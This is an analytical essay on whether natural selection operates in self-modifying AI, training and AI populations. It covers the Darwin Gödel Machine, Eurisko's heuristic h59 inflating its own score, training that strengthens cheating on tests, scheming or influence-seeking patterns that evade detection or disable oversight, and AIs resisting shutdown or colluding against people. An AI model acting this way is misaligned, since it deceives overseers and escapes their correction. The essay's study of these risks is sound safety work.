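Arthur's example is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter from A to Z, which has to spell a line from *Hamlet*. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years. Now suppose that every correct letter stays where it is. If the letters must come right in a fixed order, the expected number of spins is

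L/p − (L − 1)

where L is the number of letters and p is the chance that a spin gives the right one. With 23 letters and a chance of 1/26, this is 576 spins, or a little under ten minutes. If the letters can come right in any order, it takes about 97. There is only ever one lock, and nothing reproduces. Arthur says plainly that this is not Lewontin's kind of selection. It gives up both the population and reproduction, and replaces fitness with persistence and heredity with memory. The memory also has to be good enough, because if correct letters come loose too often, the search is no better than guessing.

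The speed of the search depends on the rule that holds correct letters in place. Someone has to build that rule into the lock, and a self-modifying AI would need an equivalent, such as a test that new code has to pass. Without one, a state stays in place only because it happens to be hard to change.

An AI that changes itself at random will pass quickly through versions that are easy to alter and spend longer in versions that are not. After many changes, we should expect to find it in a version that resists further editing, even if nobody selected that version. But a version that has crashed or broken its own editing tools also stops changing, so persistence in this sense is very different from a drive to survive. The argument also weakens if the AI chooses its changes deliberately, because it could then keep revising a version that random changes would rarely alter.

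### Keeping the better of two versions

Engineers can add a test with a simple method called the (1+1) evolution strategy. They copy the current version of a program, alter the copy, compare the two and keep the better one. The first 1 in the name stands for the parent, the second for its only offspring, and the plus sign means that both compete for a single place.

Only one version survives each round, but two exist while they are being compared. During that time Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold, because the versions differ, the copy resembles the original, and the difference affects which of them has successors.

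In the earlier example, a lone AI with a trait value of 0.5 produced a successor with 0.75, and selection contributed nothing. Suppose the AI instead makes the same change to a copy, and a tester compares the two, keeps the copy and deletes the original. Creating the copy raises the average trait value to 0.625. The original has a fitness of 0 and the copy has a fitness of 1, so the covariance between fitness and trait value is 0.0625. In the Price equation, the effect of selection is this covariance divided by the average fitness of 0.5, which is 0.125 and brings the average trait value to 0.75. The change made to the copy therefore accounts for half of the total rise, and selection accounts for the other half.

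The trait in that example was resistance to shutdown, but the tester may have been comparing something else, such as coding skill. With only two candidates, every difference between the winner and the loser covaries with fitness, so we cannot tell from one round which difference affected the result. Over many rounds, the traits that winners consistently have will be those that improve the test result or tend to accompany traits that do.

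Selection therefore depends on the criterion used by whoever compares the systems, as it did in Yudkowsky's chess tournament. An AI comparing itself with its own successor would presumably judge by its current goals and see a successor with different goals as a failure. Its goals would then be stable because the AI was protecting them, and selection would only be the means it used.

An AI might also work out a change and adopt it without comparing versions of itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal case, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. The improvement comes entirely from reasoning, because no two versions compete. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that such proofs are impossible in practice. Even a tool that looks obviously useful can confuse a coding program set up to work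 without it. An AI that cannot prove its changes are beneficial has to trust its judgement or run tests, and tests take computing power that it could have used for thinking.

### One long thought or fifty short ones

Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of this trade-off in *Creating Friendly AI*. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of computation and simulating a proposed change takes 10. It can use 990 units to think of one change and then test it. It can also try ten changes with 90 units of thought each, or fifty with 10 each. At the extreme, it can test a hundred blind mutations without any thought.

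He did not calculate which is best, but the standard formula for repeated independent tries gives an answer. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If ten independent tries each have a 10% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 65% of the time. One long try is better only if its chance of success is higher than 65%, while fifty short tries can reach 65% with a chance of just 2.1% each.

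The choice depends on how much extra thought improves a try. The table compares two possibilities for the shorter tries, with an assumed 50% chance of success for one try with 990 units.

| Number of tries | Thought per try | Overall chance if a try's chance doubles with twice the thought | Overall chance if it takes four times the thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 37% | 80% |
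| 50 | 10 | 22% | 92% |

When the returns to thought stay steady, dividing it among separate tries only wastes computation on tests. When returns diminish, many poor tries do better than one good one. When the problem needs an idea that no short try can reach, p is zero for short tries, so making more of them doesn't help.

Yudkowsky expected mature AIs to be in the first or third situation. He asked whether anyone would rather divide a human's brain among ten chimpanzees. He considered directed evolution a tool of "infant AIs", which are not yet clever enough to gain much from thinking. He found it hard to imagine a mature AI using it for anything larger than a short sorting routine. Testing a component that small takes few resources, but testing a whole AI takes so many that it makes sense to think hard about each candidate first.

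The formula also assumes that tries are independent, so it overstates the benefit of many tries if one AI makes all of them and keeps having the same bad idea. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found such repetition in systems that use language models to evolve programs. About 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines that the same run had already deleted. The best final program usually had few ancestors, so most of the budget went to branches that did not contribute to it.

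A system can also make many tries without a long line of descent. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested a method that repeatedly asks a language model for a program. The method was competitive with elaborate evolutionary systems, although no program had to outperform another to become a parent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a system that tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The agent rewrites its own Python code, but the language model it uses stays fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent, and a second language model reads the record of that agent's failures and suggests an improvement. The agent then makes the change in a copy of itself, and the system gives the copy a coding test.

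It keeps an archive of every copy that can still edit code, however badly the copy scored, and any of them can become the parent of the next one. The chance of being picked is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the agent's test score as a fraction and n is how many working copies it has already produced. The first factor favours good agents and the second favours neglected ones. An agent that scores 50% and has nine working offspring has a weight of 0.05, about the same as an agent that scores 20% and has none.

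The researchers also ran versions with other rules for choosing the parent. Their two tests were SWE-bench, a set of real faults in software projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Parent of each new agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| No changes (starting agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
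| Any version in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |

An AI that always builds on its latest version gained almost nothing. Unlike in the (1+1) strategy, a new version replaces the old one even if it scores worse, as long as it can still edit code. One bad change then makes every later change harder. Only 32.5% of the agents produced this way could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system.

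Always building on the best version so far is much closer to (1+1), since a new agent takes over only if it beats the current one. This comparison accounts for about 17 of the 27 points that separate the latest-version rule from the archive on SWE-bench, and 16 of 24 on Polyglot. So a single line of versions can get most of the benefit, as long as something compares each version with its predecessor. The archive adds the rest by keeping agents that score lower than their parents. The best SWE-bench agent had two such ancestors, and the best-so-far rule would not have built on either of them.

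These experiments are expensive and hard to repeat. A run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 for the full system and about $10,000 for the latest-version rule, so the budgets were not equal. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Another variant, in which the original agent made every change, reached only 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot. Some of the full system's improvement therefore came from agents becoming better at making changes, which selection among finished agents would not have produced on its own.

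### Does a better designer still need the archive?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, repeated the comparison with agents that can also rewrite the procedure they use to propose changes. They ran each variant five times and tested the agents on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and on designing rewards to train a simulated robot. With an archive, the median scores were 0.710 for predicting acceptance and 0.372 for designing rewards. When each new agent replaced the one before, they were 0.0 and 0.116.

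Despite the score of zero, replacement without comparison seems unreliable rather than hopeless. The starting agent scored 0.0 on the paper task because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so an agent could fail this test without being a poor judge of papers. The confidence interval for the replacement variant ran from 0.0 to 0.560, which suggests that at least one of its five runs got well past the formatting problem.

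Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) obtained a different result in *SelfSearch*, using much stronger language models from the GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 families. They compared an archive with a linear search that always revises the latest version. The archive scored clearly higher in one of four comparisons, with 86.4% against 81.8%. Linear search scored higher in the other three, but by only one or two tasks in each.

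The two searches made only ten revisions, so bad changes had less time to build up than in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both also tested every version on ten tasks and submitted the one with the highest score, so even the linear search ended with selection among versions. The starting agents already solved between 53% and 82% of the tasks, and such agents may break themselves less often, which would make an archive of earlier versions less useful.

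In Yang and colleagues' own method, each agent reads records of earlier self-modification, decides what to change, checks that the edit works and hands over to its successor. No benchmark score decides whether the successor takes over. After ten generations, the two resulting DeepSeek agents each solved 87.3% of the tasks, compared with 86.4% for the archive, at about half the search cost. On a second set of tasks, one agent's score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% and the other's fell to 66.7%.

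This roughly matches Yudkowsky's prediction that a more capable designer gains less from producing many versions and comparing them. But the margins are small and each result comes from a single search, so it is too early to conclude that comparison no longer matters.

SelfSearch also shows that two AIs can exist side by side without selection between them. Each of its two lines of agents left exactly one successor per generation, regardless of how well it performed. Because their fitness was equal, the covariance between fitness and any trait was zero. But the agents could read each other's records and copy from them. In the sixth generation of the GPT search, one agent wrote a tool for searching text and the other wrote a tool for reading long records. In the seventh, each adopted the other's tool. The number of agents had not changed, but each tool now existed in two agents instead of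 one. If selection acted anywhere, it therefore acted on the parts that agents could copy or leave behind.

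## Selection among the parts inside one AI

When the two SelfSearch agents adopted each other's tools, parts of each AI spread to the other. Parts can also spread within a single AI if it makes more copies of some than of others. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko, a program that ran on one computer but contained many competing rules.

### Eurisko's competing rules

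Eurisko made discoveries with heuristics, or rules of thumb. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the journalist George Johnson described each concept as a box with labelled slots, one of which, "Worth", held a score of up to 1,000. Lenat stored the heuristics in the same kind of box, so one heuristic could modify another.

Johnson wrote that Eurisko tested its concepts "by natural selection". In 1981, Lenat used it to design a fleet for a war game called Traveller. Eurisko simulated some 10,000 battles. It lowered the Worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 because ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them. Its fleet of 96 mostly slow, heavily armoured ships won the national tournament.

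Changing a score is closer to learning than to natural selection. But the heuristics came close to meeting Lewontin's conditions. They differed from one another, and many new ones were edited versions of old ones. One rule was to make a more general version of anything that had often been useful, so successful heuristics tended to leave more successors. Eurisko once applied this rule to a heuristic called H12, changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". Eurisko then considered the new version much more often, but it was never relevant in the extra cases, so Eurisko deleted it.

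Unlike the programs in Yudkowsky's imaginary chess tournament, Eurisko's heuristics could tamper with their own scores. Lenat noticed that the Worth of one heuristic, h59, had climbed almost to the maximum. Whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, h59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this tampering hard to prevent because the heuristics could rewrite any safeguard he added. He eventually made a small part of the code impossible for them to change.

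Lenat's story about h59 is good evidence that a scoring system inside one AI can reward a part that exploits it, even if the part is a simple rule with no desire for credit. It is weaker evidence that such parts multiply, because Lenat describes h59's score and not its descendants. Another heuristic was to delete every heuristic the program had created. Eurisko had created this heuristic too and deleted it early on, which solved the problem.

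Lenat also did some of the selecting. He read the results each morning, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the Traveller victory and Eurisko 40%.

Eurisko's successes depended on the size of the parts it changed. Lenat found that it could usefully edit short pieces of code whose purpose and format it knew, but that random changes to a large program nearly always broke the program. Similarly, when he used Eurisko to simulate the evolution of animals, random mutations achieved almost nothing, while mutations guided by heuristics brought rapid progress. An AI made of small, interchangeable parts therefore provides more usable variations for selection to act on than one in which every part depends on the others.

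### Whether a part can promote itself

Yudkowsky discusses h59 in *Creating Friendly AI*. He thinks sealing off the goal system, as Lenat did, would probably work early in any AI's development but not in the long term, when the AI may need to improve that system. He would instead have the AI treat any change that refers to its goal system as suspect, and not make such changes until it could predict their consequences.

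He also rejects the idea that a subgoal could escape the AI's control. Suppose an AI estimates that a subgoal has a 90% chance of serving a larger goal. If the stored number rose to 100%, the AI would spend more time and resources on the subgoal. But the subgoal cannot raise the number. A higher-level process chooses every action by its expected effect on the AI's final goals, and it would reject the change because it would take resources from the AI's other work.

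Whether this argument works depends on the AI's design. Eurisko's heuristics were pieces of running code that could alter the program's memory directly, and no higher-level process could predict what one of them, h59, would do. A part can promote itself if it can act without approval, or if whatever approves its actions cannot predict their effects.

An AI could also deliberately make its parts compete. Yudkowsky points out that natural evolution cannot put ten livers in one body and keep the best, because it acts on whole organisms. An AI could test ten versions of one module and copy the winner. This would be selection among parts, with the AI as the breeder. A version that exploited the test could win, as h59 did.

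### Bayes' rule and the replicator equation

Developers do not usually build today's AI systems out of rules that edit one another. They train a neural network by adjusting one set of weights many times. Nothing breeds during this process, but some patterns inside the network become stronger and others weaker. The comparison with natural selection is clearest in a simpler kind of learning, which has the same formula as selection:

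p_i′ = p_i f_i / Σ p_j f_j

Biologists call p_i′ = p_i f_i / Σ_j p_j f_j the replicator equation. Here p_i and p_i′ are a type's share of the population before and after one round, f_i is its fitness, and the sum in the denominator is the average fitness. The equation appeared in the derivation of the Price equation as q′ = qw/w̄.

Statisticians call the same formula Bayes' rule. In their version, p_i is the probability someone assigns to hypothesis i before seeing a piece of evidence, f_i is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and p_i′ is the hypothesis's new probability.

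For example, suppose the starting values of p are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and f is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The products are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.16, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each by 0.38 gives about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. These could be the shares of three strains of bacteria after a dose of antibiotic, or the probabilities a detective assigns to three suspects after finding a footprint.

Anything that follows from the formula alone is true of both strains and hypotheses. If the values of f stay fixed, their average, weighted by each type's share, cannot fall, and in this example it rises from 0.38 to about 0.52. A type whose share starts at zero stays at zero, so new strains and new hypotheses have to come from some other process.

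The formula does not show that hypotheses reproduce. The detective has one mind, and the three suspects need not be competing for anything. A bacterium that pumps out the antibiotic raises its own chance of survival, but a hypothesis cannot make the footprint fit it better. That difference matters for AI because selection can favour self-protection in a part only if the part's behaviour affects whether it lasts or spreads.

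Researchers disagree about how much the likeness between learning and selection means. Frank describes his general law of learning and selection as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016) notes that he saw little benefit in giving natural selection a Bayesian form, but argues that the benefit could grow if biological evolution turned out to be one case of a broader process of inference. The shared mathematics already lets researchers translate results about evolution into results about statistics and control systems. But such a translation cannot show whether a particular AI contains anything that reproduces.

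Gradient descent is further from natural selection than Bayes' rule is. To get from a population to a single network, Frank shrinks the differences between the population's members toward zero. The relationship between trait and fitness across the population then becomes the slope of performance at a single point, and no population remains. Adam, a common training method, uses a network's past states as a partial substitute for a population, but those states don't exist at the same time and can't leave competing successors.

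### What training strengthens

Patterns inside a network can still displace one another, because the probabilities of a model's possible responses must add up to 1. Suppose a model repairs faulty programs honestly 90% of the time and writes code that passes the tests without fixing the fault the other 10%. If the tests are poor, cheating might earn an average reward of 1.0 and honest repair only 0.6.

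If each round of training followed the replicator equation, with reward in place of fitness, cheating would rise from 10% of responses to about 16% after one round, pass half in the fifth and reach about 95% after ten. Real training algorithms use different rules, but they also tend to make better-rewarded behaviour more common.

This is selection only in a broad sense. The tendency to cheat has become stronger, but it has not reproduced inside the network. Training resembles Arthur's combination lock, in which persistence and memory take the place of reproduction and heredity. Acts of cheating do not produce one another, even if we count each as a new member of a population. The weights, which the training algorithm changes, produce all of them.

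Ordinary training also gives a pattern fewer ways to promote itself than Eurisko did. A pattern in a neural network can strengthen itself only by affecting the network's behaviour in a way that training then rewards. It cannot write its own name into a slot or edit the weights directly.

### Patterns that cause their own selection

In 2019, Paul Christiano warned that training, like an economy or an ecosystem, could produce patterns that act to expand their own influence. That year, Evan Hubinger and colleagues considered the case in which training produces a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. They compared this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who often want other things. Such a network might behave well during training to keep its goal.

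In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris turned similar ideas into the behavioural selection model. It is about "cognitive patterns", the parts of an AI's internal processing that drive its behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris first diagram what a pattern's actions can cause during training. For example, passing a test might lead to a high reward, which strengthens the pattern and so gives it influence over the AI after release. They then consider which patterns would do most to increase their own influence.

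*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three leading candidates.

| Pattern | What it pursues | Why training might keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence after training, as an end in itself | It does whatever training rewards. |
| Schemer | Some long-term goal | It seeks influence now because influence will help with the goal later. |
| Kludge | A mixture of narrower aims, such as flattering users | Those aims happen to earn reward in training. |

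All three behave the same way during training when they are most successful, so we cannot tell from good training results which one an AI has. They could behave very differently afterwards. A schemer might disable human oversight once it could, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar plan competently.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason training might favour a fitness-seeker over a schemer. A schemer has to keep track of the link between reward and its long-term goal. If this extra reasoning never changes its behaviour in training, training may gradually remove it and leave only the pursuit of reward.

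The same analysis applies the idea of selfishness to units much smaller than an AI. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, an algorithm may strengthen each action according to its "return". The return from an action at time t is

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, and an action can gain a reward of 4 now by giving up a reward of 10 ten steps later. The episode as a whole loses 6. But the later reward adds only 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, to the action's return, so training favours taking the 4.

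This resembles Lewontin's mould, in which selection among particles worked against selection among whole moulds. But language models usually receive one reward at the end of an episode. When all the actions share that reward equally, no action can increase its own reward by reducing another's.

Developers' tests and corrections can also be part of the selection pressure that determines which patterns survive inside an AI. If developers notice that an AI seeks reward and train that tendency away, they may leave behind what Redwood Research calls an influence-seeker, a pattern that seeks influence and will give up reward to avoid detection.

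The model predicts where training is likely to end up by comparing patterns that could exist, many of which may never appear in any network. It requires no population of rival AIs, or even of patterns, so it gives a reason to expect self-promoting behaviour from a lone AI, although that reason is not natural selection in Lewontin's sense.

The strength of the argument from selection depends on whether training gets close to its best-rewarded result and on what else shapes the AI. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out the effects of an AI reflecting on its own motives, which could matter more than anything the model includes. The model also leaves out cultural influences that might develop among AIs after release. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent",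 though increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. Developers may also be able to arrange training so that an AI with good motives earns nearly as much reward as any other.

### Ellen and Landry's population of parts

Selection by training stops when training ends. Remmelt Ellen, who writes about the limits of controlling AI, argues that another kind of selection would continue inside any AI that could survive without people. His argument draws on the work of his mentor, Forrest Landry.

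Ellen argues that a fully autonomous AI would have to maintain data centres, power stations, chip factories and the mines that supply them. This hardware wears out, so the AI would have to keep producing replacements. A single AI would therefore be a changing collection of parts that make other parts.

Ellen next argues that no single part of this AI would contain all of its code, whereas almost every cell in a human body contains the person's whole genome. Each part would store a small piece of a "code pool" spread across all of them, as a gene pool is spread across a population. He counts any stable arrangement inside the hardware as code if it affects what the hardware does, so his code pool includes tiny differences between chips as well as software.

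These parts would differ, partly because manufacturing is imperfect and partly because the AI would keep learning. Some variants would do more than others to keep their hardware working or to get themselves copied, and those variants would become more common over time. Ellen argues that anyone who denies this must assume that none of the quadrillions of variants ever has the slightest advantage.

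He thinks this kind of selection could be fast because software can pass between machines in seconds, without waiting for a new generation of hardware, and because the AI would produce new variants by thinking instead of waiting for lucky accidents. Ellen criticises Yudkowsky for concentrating on random mutations with a fixed advantage, such as 3% per generation. A gene's advantage can depend on the environment. The gene behind sickle-cell disease, for example, protects carriers in places with malaria and is harmful elsewhere.

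Finally, Ellen argues that the variants that survive would be those that help the AI's hardware persist. Machines can work in conditions that would kill people, so the AI would gradually make the world more suitable for machines and less so for people. No control system could predict and correct all the effects of so many changing parts.

His point about quadrillions of variants is strong in one respect, because with enough variants, some with a slight advantage would spread even though most die out by chance. By a standard estimate in population genetics, a new variant with an advantage of 0.1% has only about a 0.2% chance of spreading through a large population.

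But an advantage must also be heritable. Suppose a manufacturing accident makes one chip last twice as long as the others. If the factory builds its replacement from the standard design, the new chip doesn't inherit the advantage, so the long-lived chip is like Yudkowsky's long-lived star. Ellen's argument works better for the software in the factory's machines, because a change to that software could affect every later chip, including those in the factory's own replacement machines.

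Ellen's examples also don't show how fast harmful changes would accumulate. If an advantage keeps changing with the surroundings, as it does with the sickle-cell gene, selection may keep reversing direction. Ellen says that human extinction would take at most hundreds of years, but he supports this with an extrapolation of energy use. If the growth of the past thousand years continued, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. He does not calculate the rate of selection among parts, and leaves that to others.

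One of his readers suspected that selection inside a superintelligent AI would be very weak and its error correction very good. In that case, the effect might not be measurable before the Sun dies. Neither view has much numerical support without an estimate of the rate.

### Competition within a body

Another critic objected that a single AI system has no competitors and so faces no immediate pressure to adapt. Ellen replied that selection also happens inside a human body. Cancer cells multiply at the expense of other cells, viruses spread from cell to cell, and some stretches of DNA copy themselves to new places in the genome, though none of these is an agent in the usual sense.

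The reply refutes the claim that one organism cannot contain a population, since a body contains trillions of cells. The two-level Price equation already allows for selection among the parts of one AI.

A complex machine does not necessarily contain an evolving population. Cancer is possible because cells can divide, pass on their mutations and use resources meant for other cells. A part of an AI has no equivalent ability if it cannot cause more parts like itself to exist. A critic also objected that error correction could remove nearly all the variation that selection depends on.

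### Three copies and a vote

The simplest form of error correction is to keep three copies of every piece of code and regularly compare them. If one copy differs from the other two, the AI overwrites it with the majority version. Suppose each copy of a bit, a single 0 or 1, goes wrong between checks with probability u, independently of the others. The vote fails only if at least two copies go wrong, and the probability of that is

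3u²(1 − u) + u³ = 3u² − 2u³

The first term on the left covers the three ways exactly two copies can fail, and the second covers the failure of all three. When u is small, u³ is negligible and the total is about 3u².

If u is one in a billion, an AI with 10¹⁵ bits of code and only one copy of each would have about a million errors between checks. With three copies and a vote, the expected number falls to 0.003, or about one error in every 330 checks. With five copies, an error requires three to fail together, which has a probability of about 10u³, so the AI would average one error in about 100 billion checks.

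Voting among the copies seems enough to correct accidental copying errors, as long as the copies fail independently. But a faulty update could corrupt the same bit in every copy at once. Even if the chance of that were one in a trillion, it would be far greater than the 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ chance that two separate accidents defeat the vote. Adding more copies would not reduce this risk, because the update would corrupt them too.

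Ellen points out that an AI that corrects errors can contain errors itself, and so can a second AI that corrects the first. One reader answered that redundancy could protect the correcting AI too. For copying errors, this removes the need for an endless series of checkers, because the three copies don't have to be perfect or understand each other, as long as they fail at different times.

The formula also assumes that a bad copy does not spread between checks. If a corrupted piece of code overwrites one of its neighbours, two of the three copies are bad, and the vote will replace the good one. A fragment that doubles every hour could have almost 17 million copies after a day, so a very low initial error rate would not rule out the "brush fire" that Leitl predicted.

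### How bodies restrain cancer

Bodies have the same problem with cancer and use several defences at once. Cells repair most damage to their DNA. Many can divide only a limited number of times, and badly damaged cells usually destroy themselves. The immune system kills some of those that survive. A cancer normally has to acquire several mutations to get past these defences.

If the mutations were independent, the chance of one cell acquiring all of them would be tiny. But an early mutation may make a cell divide faster, and soon the next mutation can occur in any of millions of cells. Selection thus makes the later failures more likely, so several layers of defence protect a body less well than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

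Each person also grows from a single fertilised egg, so almost all of their cells begin with nearly the same genes, and a parent's tumour normally dies with the parent. A lone AI could imitate this by periodically restoring all its parts from one verified copy. But this would also erase anything the parts had learned since the copy was made, unless the AI first checked the new knowledge and added it to the copy.

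The critic had mentioned immune defences against tumours as evidence that a system can restrain its parts. Ellen answered that bodies have such defences because ancestors with better ones left more descendants. A lone AI would have no population of rivals to improve its defences in this way. The critic accepted that somebody would have to build them on purpose, and that this could be difficult because a single failure would let a self-copying fragment escape. But the critic thought that defences built with enough understanding of the system might prevent such copying from ever starting.

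Ellen went further and argued that selection would remove any safeguard that protected people at the AI's expense, much as it would remove an immune system that killed useful gut bacteria. This assumes that parts without the safeguard can already make more copies of themselves than parts with it. If the AI controls all copying and gives every new part the safeguard, parts that lack it leave no successors, however efficient they are. Selection could weaken the safeguard only after the AI began to lose that control.

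### Variants that arise through learning

A vote can fix copying errors because there is a correct version to restore. Learning, however, is supposed to change an AI's code. If one of three copies learns something useful and the other two do not, a simple vote will erase what that copy learned. If the AI instead accepts the change and gives it to all three, the vote will preserve it whether it is useful or harmful.

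The AI therefore has to judge what the new code does, which Ellen argues is much harder than comparing bits. A program that checks text for the word "kill" needs context to tell a threat from a film title. A neural network may also pass every ordinary test but contain a hidden response that only a particular input triggers. Ellen considers it impossible in practice to search for all such triggers.

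Selection needs variation among the parts, so a hidden fault is not enough. If the AI does all its learning in one place and then sends the same update to every part, even a harmful update creates no variation among them. Selection can begin if parts in different places learn different things and copy from one another, because some lessons can then spread further than others.

Central updates would keep the parts alike but limit how well each part could adapt to local conditions. Ellen thinks an AI with very reliable constraints might be unable to learn enough to survive on its own. One reader asked where that limit lies, since a trade-off does not show that a safe and capable AI is impossible. The reader suggested a fixed core that holds the AI's goals and controls a changing set of tools.

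Such a core could prevent uncontrolled spread by deciding which new tools to copy. It would not have to predict everything the tools did, but it would need some way to judge them. Lenat's protected code kept Eurisko's heuristics from rewriting their safeguards, but it could not guarantee that a high-scoring heuristic was useful. A heuristic could also earn a high score by producing worthless conjectures that happened to meet Eurisko's standards.

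## When many AIs form a population that evolves

A fixed core can restrain copying inside one AI because it controls everything the AI copies, but nothing has that control over the AI systems that rival companies build, sell and imitate. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that such systems will evolve, and that the most influential ones will probably be selfish.

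His argument has two premises, that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. He illustrates the second with two invented stories. In the first, a careful company called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it at a price that discourages competitors, so its researchers' good intentions shape almost every AI. In the second, which he finds more realistic, many companies adapt AIs to their own purposes. Some tell their AIs not to break the law, while others tell them only to avoid getting caught. The companies hand over more decisions to AIs each year because those that hold back lose business.

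### Why there would be more than one

Hendrycks doubts that one AI will overtake all the others almost overnight. He expects AIs to spread gradually and to master some tasks before others. Several AIs can also work on tasks in parallel, whereas a single AI would have to do them one at a time. Armies, companies and private users will adapt AIs to their different needs. A single fault is less likely to destroy a varied population, just as a disease is less likely to wipe out a field of mixed crops. A group of AIs that pool their answers is also usually more accurate than one AI.

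Some of these are reasons to expect many AIs, but not to expect variation among them. A company that wants work done in parallel can run a thousand copies of one model. Resilience benefits the whole population, but Hendrycks himself argues that evolution does not work for the good of the species, so we cannot expect selection to preserve variety for the sake of resilience. Customers' differing needs are a better argument for variation, because each customer gains directly from having an AI that differs from other people's.

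### Whether AIs meet Lewontin's conditions

AIs could vary in their goals, their understanding of the world and their ability to plan. Heredity, which Hendrycks calls "retention", could occur because developers copy and modify existing systems and AIs can imitate one another. Even a team that trains a new model from scratch usually reuses designs, data and training environments that worked before. Fitness would differ because people will copy and imitate some AIs more than others.

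Hendrycks holds that any influence of one generation on the next is enough for retention. That makes the condition easy to meet, but weak inheritance weakens the effect of selection. Suppose selection among existing AIs would raise the average of some trait from 0.5 to 0.75 if all copies were exact. If new models inherit a tenth of what sets their predecessors apart from the average, the average rises only to 0.525.

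He concludes that natural selection is certain and that only its intensity is in question. In his view, selection will be intense if AIs are varied, adapt rapidly and face strong competition. But rapid adaptation is an unreliable sign of strong selection, because it can also come from redesign. Harris thinks advanced AIs may design descendants that have little in common with them after a single generation. Selection would then have far fewer inherited traits to build on.

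### From selection to selfish behaviour

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others. It requires no malice or intention. Male lions often kill cubs that another male fathered, which leads the mother to mate again sooner. A male that cared for all cubs equally would have fewer of his own, so a gene for equal care would not last.

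Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to two AIs, one that is easy to switch off and one that a company has built into its daily operations. The company is more likely to switch off the first, so the second is more likely to survive and spread. An AI could also spread because it is useful, because it only appears useful, or because it acquires resources that help it do its owner's work. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), he gives the example of algorithms that recommend videos and posts. Platforms refine the ones that hold people's attention and discontinue the rest, so the most addictive ones survive.

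His definition of selfishness is very broad. He counts an AI as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves someone without a job, even if the AI does not know what a human is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. In this sense, selection favours selfish AIs almost by definition. This does not imply that AIs will lie to their owners or resist being switched off. As in Yudkowsky's chess tournament, that depends on what gets an AI copied, which may differ between a program that recommends videos and one that manages a power station.

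Hendrycks agrees that selfishness in his sense does not always involve protecting oneself or seeking power. For example, a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder helps spread the genes it shares with the rest of the hive.

### Why cooperation might leave people out

Hendrycks examines the main explanations for why animals help one another and argues that the same mechanisms would not lead evolved AIs to protect people for long. Animals may help those who can return the favour, or help to gain a good reputation. Either motive would make an AI helpful to us only while we had something to offer it.

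Another explanation is kin selection, in which animals help relatives who carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition for this as

rb > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. The relatedness r measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to share the helper's heritable traits. It is 1 for an exact copy and about 0.5 for a brother or sister. AIs share so little information with us that r would be close to zero, and kin selection would make them favour one another instead. Cooperative groups can also outcompete uncooperative ones, but Hendrycks expects groups made up only of AIs to do better than mixed groups once people no longer contribute anything.

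Very intelligent AIs might also discover moral truths and act on them. Hendrycks points out that this would keep us safe only if such truths exist, reason can find them, they are good for humans, and AIs choose to follow them. An AI that aimed to maximise total pleasure might decide that machines could experience it more efficiently than we do.

### What he proposes

Hendrycks recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, in the hope that each will catch some of what the others miss. One is to give AIs goals that reflect many moral views. An AI could simulate a "moral parliament", in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true, and act on the result of their negotiations. Another is an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions. He also wants better tools for inspecting neural networks.

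Other safeguards apply to the whole population. AIs could form a "Leviathan", a group that works together to stop any member from seizing too much power. This would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it could be disastrous if the AIs colluded against people. Governments could also regulate AI as strictly as they regulate aviation.

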